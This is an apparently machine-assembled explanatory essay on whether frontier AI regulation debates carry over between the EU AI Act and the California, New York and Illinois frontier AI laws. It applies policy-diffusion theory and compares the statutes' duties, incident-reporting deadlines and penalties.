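# Do debates over frontier AI regulation carry over between Europe and the United States?

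## Frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States, and four kinds of transfer

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union adopted binding rules for them in 2024, as one chapter of its AI Act. California enacted a statute in September 2025, and New York followed within three months and Illinois in July 2026. The United States has no general federal law on the subject, though the White House and some members of Congress have tried to limit what the states may do.

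Many of the same companies, campaign groups and scientists have argued their case in several of these places. They may all be having one debate, in which a win for regulation in Brussels helps its supporters in Sacramento and a veto in Sacramento hurts them in Albany. But two laws can look alike because one legislature copied the other, because both copied a third text, or because the same event alarmed both, and telling these explanations apart takes different evidence.

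### The models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to apply in court, so legislators use a proxy that developers can calculate, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The cutoff is called a training compute threshold. The EU's is 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as many. The smallest computing cluster that California's legislators proposed to regulate in 2024 would perform 10^20 operations a second at its theoretical maximum, and would take about twelve days at that speed to reach 10^26.

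Few organisations can pay for a 10^25 training run, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated to cost tens of millions of euros. It attributed the models in the EU's top category to "a handful of companies". The American statutes narrow the group further by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all five of which are American or American-owned.

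Europe has its own developers, such as Mistral AI in France, but a legislator in Brussels who votes for frontier rules is mostly regulating foreign firms, while a governor of California is regulating an important local industry. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), which explains Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the state's first frontier bill, opens with the argument that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Arguments about lost innovation may therefore carry different weight in the two places.

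### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, then amend the proposal and must both agree to it. No single politician holds a veto. The AI Act took this route. It is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

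Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to businesses that build on it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's announcement, which Malta's data protection authority relayed in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI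 Code of Practice*, the AI Office could enforce them against new models only from August 2026 and against existing models from August 2027.

The duties are brief and general, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and one on safety and security for the few with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55(2) a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Meta declined to sign, but Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies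 sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories.

In July 2026 Parliament and Council amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main benefit to businesses is more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses, as White & Case explain in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### California, New York and Illinois

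In an American state, a bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a large enough majority but rarely do, so the governor of California or New York has far more influence over whether a bill becomes law than any one person has in the EU.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing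 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that a threshold based on size could miss smaller but dangerous systems.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which omits SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. All frontier developers must issue a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents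 to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The severe risks are those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Act protects employees who report such dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

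New York's legislature had already passed its own bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The resulting law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 in outline but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state, and an office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

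The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it is the first of the three to make developers pay for an annual independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours from that date, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start only on 1 January 2028. Its penalties match New York's.

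### The federal government

A federal statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. It can displace state law, which American lawyers call preemption. SB 53 includes a clause saying that the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Federal attempts to block state AI laws have so far fallen short. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal a state statute, because an executive order directs the federal government's own staff. The GW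 Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not with stopping the frontier laws.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combines duties on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification with a three-year preemption clause. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes that clause as a block on state regulation of AI development. The draft has no legal force, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comment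 on it before any formal introduction.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Washington | President Biden signs an executive order on AI with a 10^26 reporting threshold |
| December 2023 | Brussels | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement on the AI Act |
| 7 February 2024 | Sacramento | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 13 June 2024 | Brussels | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act |
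| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Sacramento | The legislature passes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Sacramento | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | Albany | The legislature passes the original RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | Washington | The Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws |
| 10 July 2025 | Brussels | The Commission receives the final Code of Practice |
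| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Sacramento | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | Washington | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| 19 December 2025 | Albany | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Albany | Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act |
| 29 May 2026 | Springfield | The legislature passes SB 315 |
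| 4 June 2026 | Washington | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act |
| 6 July 2026 | Springfield | Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The AI Office can enforce the rules against new models |

### Four kinds of transfer

People who speak of one jurisdiction "influencing" another can mean at least four things.

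Argument transfer is the use in one legislature of an argument, example or expert opinion from another. New York's final statute includes findings, which are statements of why legislators acted and impose no duties. One finding is that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them disclose enough, so disclosure has to be mandatory. California's legislators had given the same reason in SB 53, in nearly the same sentence, which makes the borrowing easy to spot. A witness at a hearing would normally rephrase a borrowed argument, and only a citation or an admission would then show where it came from.

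Text transfer occurs when one jurisdiction adopts a provision, definition or wording from another. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as California does, including the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars and the mention of theft by false pretense. Two drafting offices would not arrive at that definition separately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template. The match does not show which of the other two laws Illinois drew on, since its drafters could have worked from New York's text as easily as from California's. Some of the shared content is older than either law. Inside Global Tech traced concepts in SB 1047 to the White House order of 2023, which already used the figure of 10^26.

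An outcome effect occurs when a victory or defeat in one place changes the chance or content of a law in another. New York may be an example. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* asked whether Hochul would bring the New York bill closer to it. The final text has no such ban and much lower fines. Hochul said the original lacked specificity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments addressed this by aligning the bill with California's law. This is an outcome effect only if Hochul would have signed something different had SB 53 failed.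 That seems likely, given how closely the new text follows California's, but Hochul could have demanded lower fines anyway.

Compliance spillover occurs when a company applies one jurisdiction's rules to its conduct elsewhere, without any new law there. For example, a developer might design safety tests to satisfy the EU's Code and then run them on a model it sells only in America. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many global companies did with the EU's data protection regulation, and Brookings expects SB 53 to work as a national standard. Neither source offers evidence of a frontier developer applying one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere.

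Legal recognition of foreign rules is a separate matter, and commentators have confused the two. Brookings gives the AI Act as an example of a standard that California will accept in place of its own, but California's statute lets state officials designate only federal laws, regulations or guidance, and only for incident reporting. A different Illinois bill does contain a European option. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would treat a developer that agrees to be bound by EU safety requirements as having met the bill's own publication requirements. That would be a new law, so it would not be spillover either.

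Evidence of one kind of transfer is weak evidence of the others. Copied definitions prove that a drafter had the other text, but not that the other state's debate persuaded anybody or that the bill would have failed without it. An argument from one side of the Atlantic can also be fully considered on the other and rejected. Spillover could either weaken or strengthen opposition to a law. Companies that already pay to comply with European rules have less reason to fight similar ones at home, but their lobbyists can also argue that a state has no need to require what the companies already do. Company records alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

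Timing can also mislead, because common shocks, events that move several legislatures at once, can make them look as if they were following each other. The draft federal act came out of months of negotiation, according to LawAI, so Illinois may not have prompted it by passing SB 315 six days before it appeared. Trahan's stated motive for joining was the announcement of what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do in cyberattacks, which legislators in Illinois and Brussels could also read.

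## What political science predicts about laws and arguments crossing borders

Political scientists have studied since the 1960s how policies spread from one government to another, which they call policy diffusion. Most of their evidence comes from policies that dozens of countries or hundreds of cities considered over decades, such as taxes, welfare and smoking bans. Frontier AI has so far produced four laws and one prominent veto, too few for the same statistical analysis. The theories are still useful because they predict different outcomes in one legislature after a bill succeeds or fails in another.

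Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say that a policy diffuses when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides alone, in response to its own economy, parties and institutions. They set out four ways diffusion could happen instead: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested the same four mechanisms, calling emulation "imitation", on anti-smoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They checked whether each city adopted rules in a given year on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants or young people's access to cigarettes. They controlled for the city's size, income and education, and for smoking rates and lobbying in its state.

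### Learning from success and failure

Lawmakers learn when evidence from elsewhere changes what they believe a policy will do. Shipan and Volden could not measure how well a restriction worked in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn: the share of a state's population already living under that restriction. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the restriction rose by 49%. The estimate shrank by about a fifth when they controlled for the other mechanisms.

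Smoking bans suit this measure because they worked and cities rarely repealed them, but a new AI law has no such record. If legislators in Albany wanted proof that SB 53 had prevented harm, its enactment would have little influence on them for years.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes learning that a policy achieved its aims from learning that it was good politics. Evidence about the politics arrives sooner. If a governor signs a frontier AI bill and loses no support, other governors learn that they can probably do the same. After a veto, other governors have reason to avoid that bill, but drafters can read the stated objections and remove the clauses that caused them. If policymakers learn this way, a bill's defeat in one place should make the same bill less likely elsewhere, and perhaps a milder one more likely.

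Craig Volden has also studied how states respond to each other's policy failures. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) examined changes to a children's health insurance programme and found that states copied successful policies more than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that saved money. *Failures* (Volden 2016) compared the 50 states in pairs, using welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002, and counted poor results on employment, welfare rolls or poverty as failure. When both states had a policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar and when the other state had a professional legislature. *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, a summary from the Batten School at Volden's university, adds that conservative states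 did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal ones.

Volden's finding about failed policies does not apply to SB 1047, because the failures he studied were laws in force with bad results, and SB 1047 was vetoed before it could have any. The finding would become relevant if California's safety frameworks turned out to be useless paperwork, or if developers withdrew their models from Europe because of the AI Act. Even then, the ideological condition suggests that a conservative member of Congress would discount evidence that the AI Act was working, and a Californian Democrat would discount evidence that it was failing. Applying the condition to Europe is an extrapolation, since Volden compared only American states.

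### Competition

Governments compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue, and a rule that drives business away is harder to adopt while rivals do without it. Shipan and Volden measured this pressure on a city by counting the people within ten miles who lived without a given restriction, relative to the city's own population. A city with three equally large neighbours that lacked the rule had 14% lower odds of adopting it than a city with no near neighbours. They also tested whether cities stay permissive to attract customers from stricter neighbours, and found no support for it.

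A victory for regulation in a rival location should therefore make a similar law easier to pass, and a defeat should make it harder. A repeal would probably do more damage than a failed bill. Simmons and colleagues describe a group of governments that can all sustain heavy regulation until one loosens its rules, which gives the others strong incentives to follow. This holds as long as investors believe that the looser rules attract investment, whether or not they do.

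The mechanism may be weaker for frontier AI than the rhetoric about innovation implies. A restaurant can escape a city's smoking ban by moving ten miles, but a developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply with the AI Act to sell its model in Europe, and with New York's law to operate it in New York. Legislators may still fear that a company will close an office in protest, and that fear should be greater in California than in the EU or Illinois.

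### Imitation

Governments also copy a policy because of who adopted it, with little regard for what the policy did. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, define this kind of copying as based on how appropriate a policy seems rather than on its results.

To detect imitation, Shipan and Volden looked at the nearest bigger city in the same state. If that neighbour already had a restriction, a city was three times as likely to adopt one in any given year, though the estimate fell by more than half once they controlled for the other mechanisms. When they used the neighbour's policy from two years earlier, the imitation effect dropped by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition dropped by less than a quarter. Large cities imitated less than small ones.

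When an admired government passes a law, others should thus copy it quickly or not at all. A failed bill should have little effect elsewhere, since it leaves no law to copy. Simmons and colleagues add that governments tend to follow those they regard as peers, often because of a shared language or history. On that reasoning, Illinois would imitate California more readily than the EU, and California, as the largest state, would be the least inclined to imitate others. Imitated laws can also have little practical effect. Simmons and colleagues cite developing countries that ratified treaties on welfare rights without the money to honour them.

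### Coercion

A more powerful government can force a less powerful one's decision. In Shipan and Volden's data, an ordinary state smoking law cut the odds that a city would pass its own by 26%, and a law that explicitly preempted local rules cut them by 94%. Tobacco companies were losing fights in cities, so they pursued preemption to win them in state capitals instead.

The threat of preemption can speed up lawmaking. When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, it gave localities three months to pass rules that would remain in force. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. A federal preemption statute should therefore nearly stop new state AI laws in the area it covers, but a long, public attempt to pass one might lead states to act sooner. If the attempt fails, states will be free to act but will have no new reason to do so.

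Neither Washington nor Brussels can preempt the other's laws, so coercion across the Atlantic would mean something like a trade threat. Simmons and colleagues would require evidence of who wanted the change and how they applied pressure before concluding that coercion worked. They also warn that governments sometimes welcome outside pressure because it gives them cover for what they already want to do. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that the European Commission considered pausing the AI Act under pressure from the Trump administration, combined with similar signals from European companies and politicians. Those European signals make it difficult to say how much the American pressure mattered.

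### The California effect and the Brussels effect

A strict law can also spread through companies, without a second government agreeing to it. The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in the 1990s. California has a large market and tends to set strict environmental and consumer rules, which manufacturers must meet to sell there. Making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two, so they sell the Californian version in other states too.

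Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the EU. The legal scholar's later and shorter account, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread in this way:

1. Its market is too large for companies to abandon. EU rules on recycling cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but hardly touched American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
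2. It has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. It prefers strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily leave. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas capital can move to another financial centre.
5. Companies cannot cheaply divide their conduct between markets.

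In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says the fifth condition matters most to the analysis and can hold for legal, technical or economic reasons. For example, companies cannot complete a global merger in only some countries. They may also be unable to separate European data from the rest, or the cost of separating it may wipe out the savings.

Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies voluntarily applying EU rules outside the EU, and "de jure Brussels effect" for foreign legislators adopting those rules. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that already pays to comply with EU rules has a reason to want its domestic rivals to pay too. Bradford notes that the de jure effect often never follows.

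*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes the choice facing a developer that has decided to stay in the EU and has paid to comply with its law. The developer can sell the EU version of its model everywhere or maintain a second version for other markets. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Outside the EU | EU version everywhere | Separate version |
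|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 985 | 1,000 |
| Cost of complying with rules | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of maintaining a second version | 0 | 40 |
| Profit | 975 | 955 |

The EU version loses some customers and costs more to run, but the company still earns $20 million more by selling it everywhere. If a second version cost less than $20 million to maintain, the company would earn more with two.

A law elsewhere can change the company's decision. Suppose the second version costs $15 million, so that it yields a profit of $980 million and the company prefers to keep it. California then passes a law that the EU version already satisfies but that adds $8 million to the cost of the second version. Profit from the second version falls to $972 million, and the company switches to the European standard worldwide. Neither law would have been enough alone, so a California law can extend the reach of an EU law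 even if no legislator in either place has read the other's statute.

The example also shows why the answer will differ from rule to rule. A requirement that changes how developers train a model is expensive to confine to Europe, because the company would have to train a second model. A company can more easily confine a requirement to send a document to the AI Office, since it can choose not to send the document to anyone else.

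### Two forecasts for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, when the Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. They focused on high-risk uses such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought companies would probably apply parts of the Act worldwide, especially the requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They thought this was also likely for general-purpose models in some cases, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required changes early in development, such as different pre-training.

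They were much less confident that Congress would copy the Act. They found few cases of the United States using an EU rule as a model, though they did not give a number. They had even less evidence of EU rules spreading through company lobbying, which they knew had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. American and Californian rules had often spread that way.

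They therefore expected any European influence on federal law to come through the states. California had already adopted privacy rules similar to the EU's, and it might do the same for AI. If enough states followed, companies would lobby Congress for similar national rules, as they had over environmental law. The forecast is weakest at this last step, because a company facing several state laws can instead ask Congress to replace them with less strict rules.

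Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right model for AI. The alternative is experimentalist governance, a model from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which independent governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another's results and copy selectively. No government sets the standard for the rest, and the EU should copy other governments as well as be copied by them.

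Crum argues that the EU's privacy law spread because a few internet platforms dominated their industry and could not easily separate European users from others. Crum expects the AI market to be more fragmented, since customers can swap one model for another and developers can tailor applications to each country. Crum also argues that companies will be less hostile to regulation than in earlier fights, because they need governments to vouch for products that the public does not yet trust.

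The rest of Crum's case is about the Act itself, which Crum finds mostly procedural. It requires companies to assess and document risks, but leaves the actual standards for other bodies to set later. It also has two quite different systems of supervision, with national authorities responsible for most high-risk uses and the AI Office for general-purpose models. Crum thinks other governments will have trouble copying a law that leaves so much open. Companies and experts will also bring foreign experience into the codes of practice, so Brussels will set the rules less unilaterally.

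The argument about fragmentation works better for AI applications than for frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. Procedural laws also don't seem especially hard to copy. SB 53 is mostly procedural too, and Illinois reproduced much of it within a year. Crum's account allows for convergence, partial copying and lasting differences, so few outcomes could refute it. Its most testable claim is that influence runs in both directions, and one clear case of the EU borrowing from an American state would support it over Bradford's theory.

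### Experts, campaigners and the choice of venue

Arguments also depend on people to spread them. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aims. He expected officials to rely on such experts when a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain. He also expected the experts' influence to last if they gained positions in government.

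Frontier AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty, but it meets the condition of expert agreement much less well. Prominent AI scientists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so a legislator can choose between rival groups with equally impressive credentials.

Experts can also influence which evidence governments act on. Simmons and colleagues summarise research by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang on rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that cuts had helped other economies but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors had helped. Economists had already defined the cuts as the solution. If AI policy works similarly, a report that SB 53 is going well will persuade mainly policymakers whose advisers already favour such laws.

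Even a clear link between an expert and a law doesn't prove that the expert influenced it. Many Latin American officials who liberalised their economies had trained at the University of Chicago, but Simmons and colleagues point out that their governments may have sent them there because they already wanted free-market policies. Likewise, a senator who invites a famous scientist to testify for a bill may have already decided to support it. The same problem applies to the named experts who have advised on both sides of the Atlantic.

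In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied transnational advocacy networks, which are groups of campaigners in several countries who share values and exchange information. The best-known pattern they described is the boomerang, in which activists whose own government ignores them find allies abroad, who then press that government. They expected such campaigns to succeed when the issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable people, when a short causal chain links the harm to somebody responsible, and when the target has something to lose.

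Warnings about a future AI catastrophe fit those conditions badly because the victims are hypothetical and the causal chain is long. Harm to children from chatbots fits them better. The leverage is also unusual, because Brussels has little influence over Congress but can impose duties directly on American companies. An American campaign group may therefore find it more useful to lobby for rules in Brussels than to ask Europeans to lobby Washington.

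Venue shopping means taking a policy dispute lost in one political body to another that might decide differently. It requires a second body with authority over the same conduct, a more favourable majority or procedure there, and enough money for another campaign. Frontier AI suits this strategy well because the EU, California, New York and the US federal government can all regulate the same developer.

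Shipan and Volden found a hint of venue shopping in their smoking data. Cities tended to adopt more restrictions in states where tobacco lobbyists made up a larger share of all registered lobbyists, perhaps because health campaigners had given up on the state legislature. They treated this finding cautiously, because an industry that was strong at the state level might have been just as strong in the cities. Companies can also shop for venues, as the tobacco industry did when it sought state laws to preempt local ones. The theory predicts that a defeat in one place will increase campaigning in another, but it offers little basis for predicting whether the new campaign will succeed.

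### Similar laws without any influence

Gilardi (2016) distinguishes convergence, in which policies become more alike, from diffusion, which is one possible cause of convergence. A common shock is another possible cause.

Imagine that legislatures A and B each hold 200 sessions at the same times. Half of the sessions follow an alarming AI incident, and in those each legislature has a 60% chance of passing a law. In the other sessions the chance is 10%. Neither legislature pays attention to the other.

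| Sessions | B's laws when A passes one | B's laws when A passes none |
|---|---:|---:|
| After an incident | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Quiet | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All | 37 of 70 (53%) | 33 of 130 (25%) |

The upper rows show that A's example has no effect on whether B acts. The incidents alone produce the whole pattern, but an observer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that A's example doubles the chance that B will act.

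Shipan and Volden could deal with much of this problem statistically because they had more than 32,000 observations, each covering one city, one policy and one year. They controlled for each year separately to account for nationwide changes in opinion. Researchers cannot do anything similar with four frontier laws.

A shared source can also make it look as if one government's law influenced another's. Many countries adopted privacy laws resembling the EU's 1995 directive, an apparent case of the Brussels effect, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that some scholars credit an earlier Council of Europe convention, which had influenced the directive itself. They add that it is difficult to tell whether governments are following the EU's approach to AI or responding to the same need.

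Shocks and diffusion can also both influence the same laws. Simmons and colleagues argue that governments hit by the same shock still have to decide how to respond, and that they look at one another when they do. Two legislatures might act in the same month because of an incident, for example, and choose the same definition because one copied the other.

### Observations that would tell the mechanisms apart

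With so few laws to compare, the most useful evidence is the order of events, the wording of drafts and what the participants said at the time.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Legislators cite results from elsewhere, or drop clauses that sank an earlier bill | They act before results exist and keep the clauses that failed |
| Competition | Legislators wait until rival locations for AI companies have acted | They act first, despite warnings that companies will leave |
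| Imitation | They quickly copy a prominent law, including details that do not suit them | They rework the text and debate its effects at length |
| Coercion | A government changes course after a specific threat | It wanted the change before the threat |
| Brussels or California effect | Companies apply the strict rule elsewhere before any law there requires it | Companies keep separate practices for each market |
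| Experts and advocacy networks | Officials change their position after advice from people active in both places | Officials chose advisers who already agreed with them |
| Venue shopping | A group moves money or staff to a new venue after a loss | It had planned both campaigns from the start |
| Common shock | Sponsors in both places cite the same event, and their texts differ | The drafts predate the event, or one copies the other |

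A bill's defeat is better evidence than its passage of which mechanism is at work. When a bill passes, nearly every mechanism predicts more laws of the same kind, and so does a common shock that has not yet worn off. The predictions differ when a bill fails. Competition should lead to fewer laws in rival locations, learning to milder bills, venue shopping to more campaigning elsewhere, and imitation to no change.

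## What the texts of the laws share

Bills and statutes are public and dated, so anyone can check what they have in common and which came first. A shared sentence is stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared requirement, because two legislatures can reach the same requirement independently, while a shared sentence usually means that one drafter worked from the other's text. Researchers have looked for shared requirements by reading frontier AI laws side by side, and for shared sentences by searching large collections of bills with software.

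### Nine documents side by side

The broadest close reading is *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its comparison runs through June 2026 and covers nine documents. Six are state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that have not passed. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments that 20 AI companies signed in May 2024, and transparency rules that Anthropic proposed. CSIS chose Anthropic's text over other companies' policies because it was written for legislators.

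CSIS found four obligations in all nine documents: writing a safety framework, publishing it (with redactions if necessary), assessing the risks of the developer's models, and taking measures to reduce those risks. Every document except Anthropic's proposal also includes security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. All but the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act include whistleblower protections, though the first version of the RAISE Act had them.

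The texts have less in common than a list of four measures suggests. CSIS describes a safety framework as a document that typically sets out risk assessments and mitigations, so the four measures nearly amount to one requirement that developers write down how they manage severe risks, do what they wrote and let the public read it. Some of the similarity also comes from the selection, because CSIS chose the Michigan and Massachusetts bills partly for their structural resemblance to SB 53 and RAISE.

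The documents differ outside this core. Only SB 1047 had a shutdown requirement. California's legislators added an annual outside audit to SB 53 in July 2025, to begin in 2030, but removed it before passage. New York dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act. Both laws now require developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors, while Illinois requires such an audit. The EU's Code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators.

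CSIS suggests on this basis that some American legislators may be willing to go further than European ones. But CSIS is comparing two different kinds of check, and a legislature could easily want one without the other. An evaluator tests what a model can do, whereas the auditor in SB 53 would have checked whether the developer had followed its own plan.

The table sets out the main terms of the Code and four American texts.

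| Text | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Models above 10^25 operations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Evaluation of models, with exceptions | None of its own; the AI Office enforces the AI Act |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | 72 hours | Annual audit | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
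| SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | 15 days | Disclosure only | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, final text (2026) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Disclosure only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rows for SB 53 and RAISE follow the statutory wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, and in New York State Assembly bill A9449 (2026). Both laws cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms.

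CSIS gets some of these details wrong. It dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, a year late, and gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, though the statute sets 72 hours. It also puts SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuned versions of existing models at 10^25 operations, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives three times that. These errors don't change the overall pattern, but CSIS is more reliable on which duties the documents share than on their exact terms.

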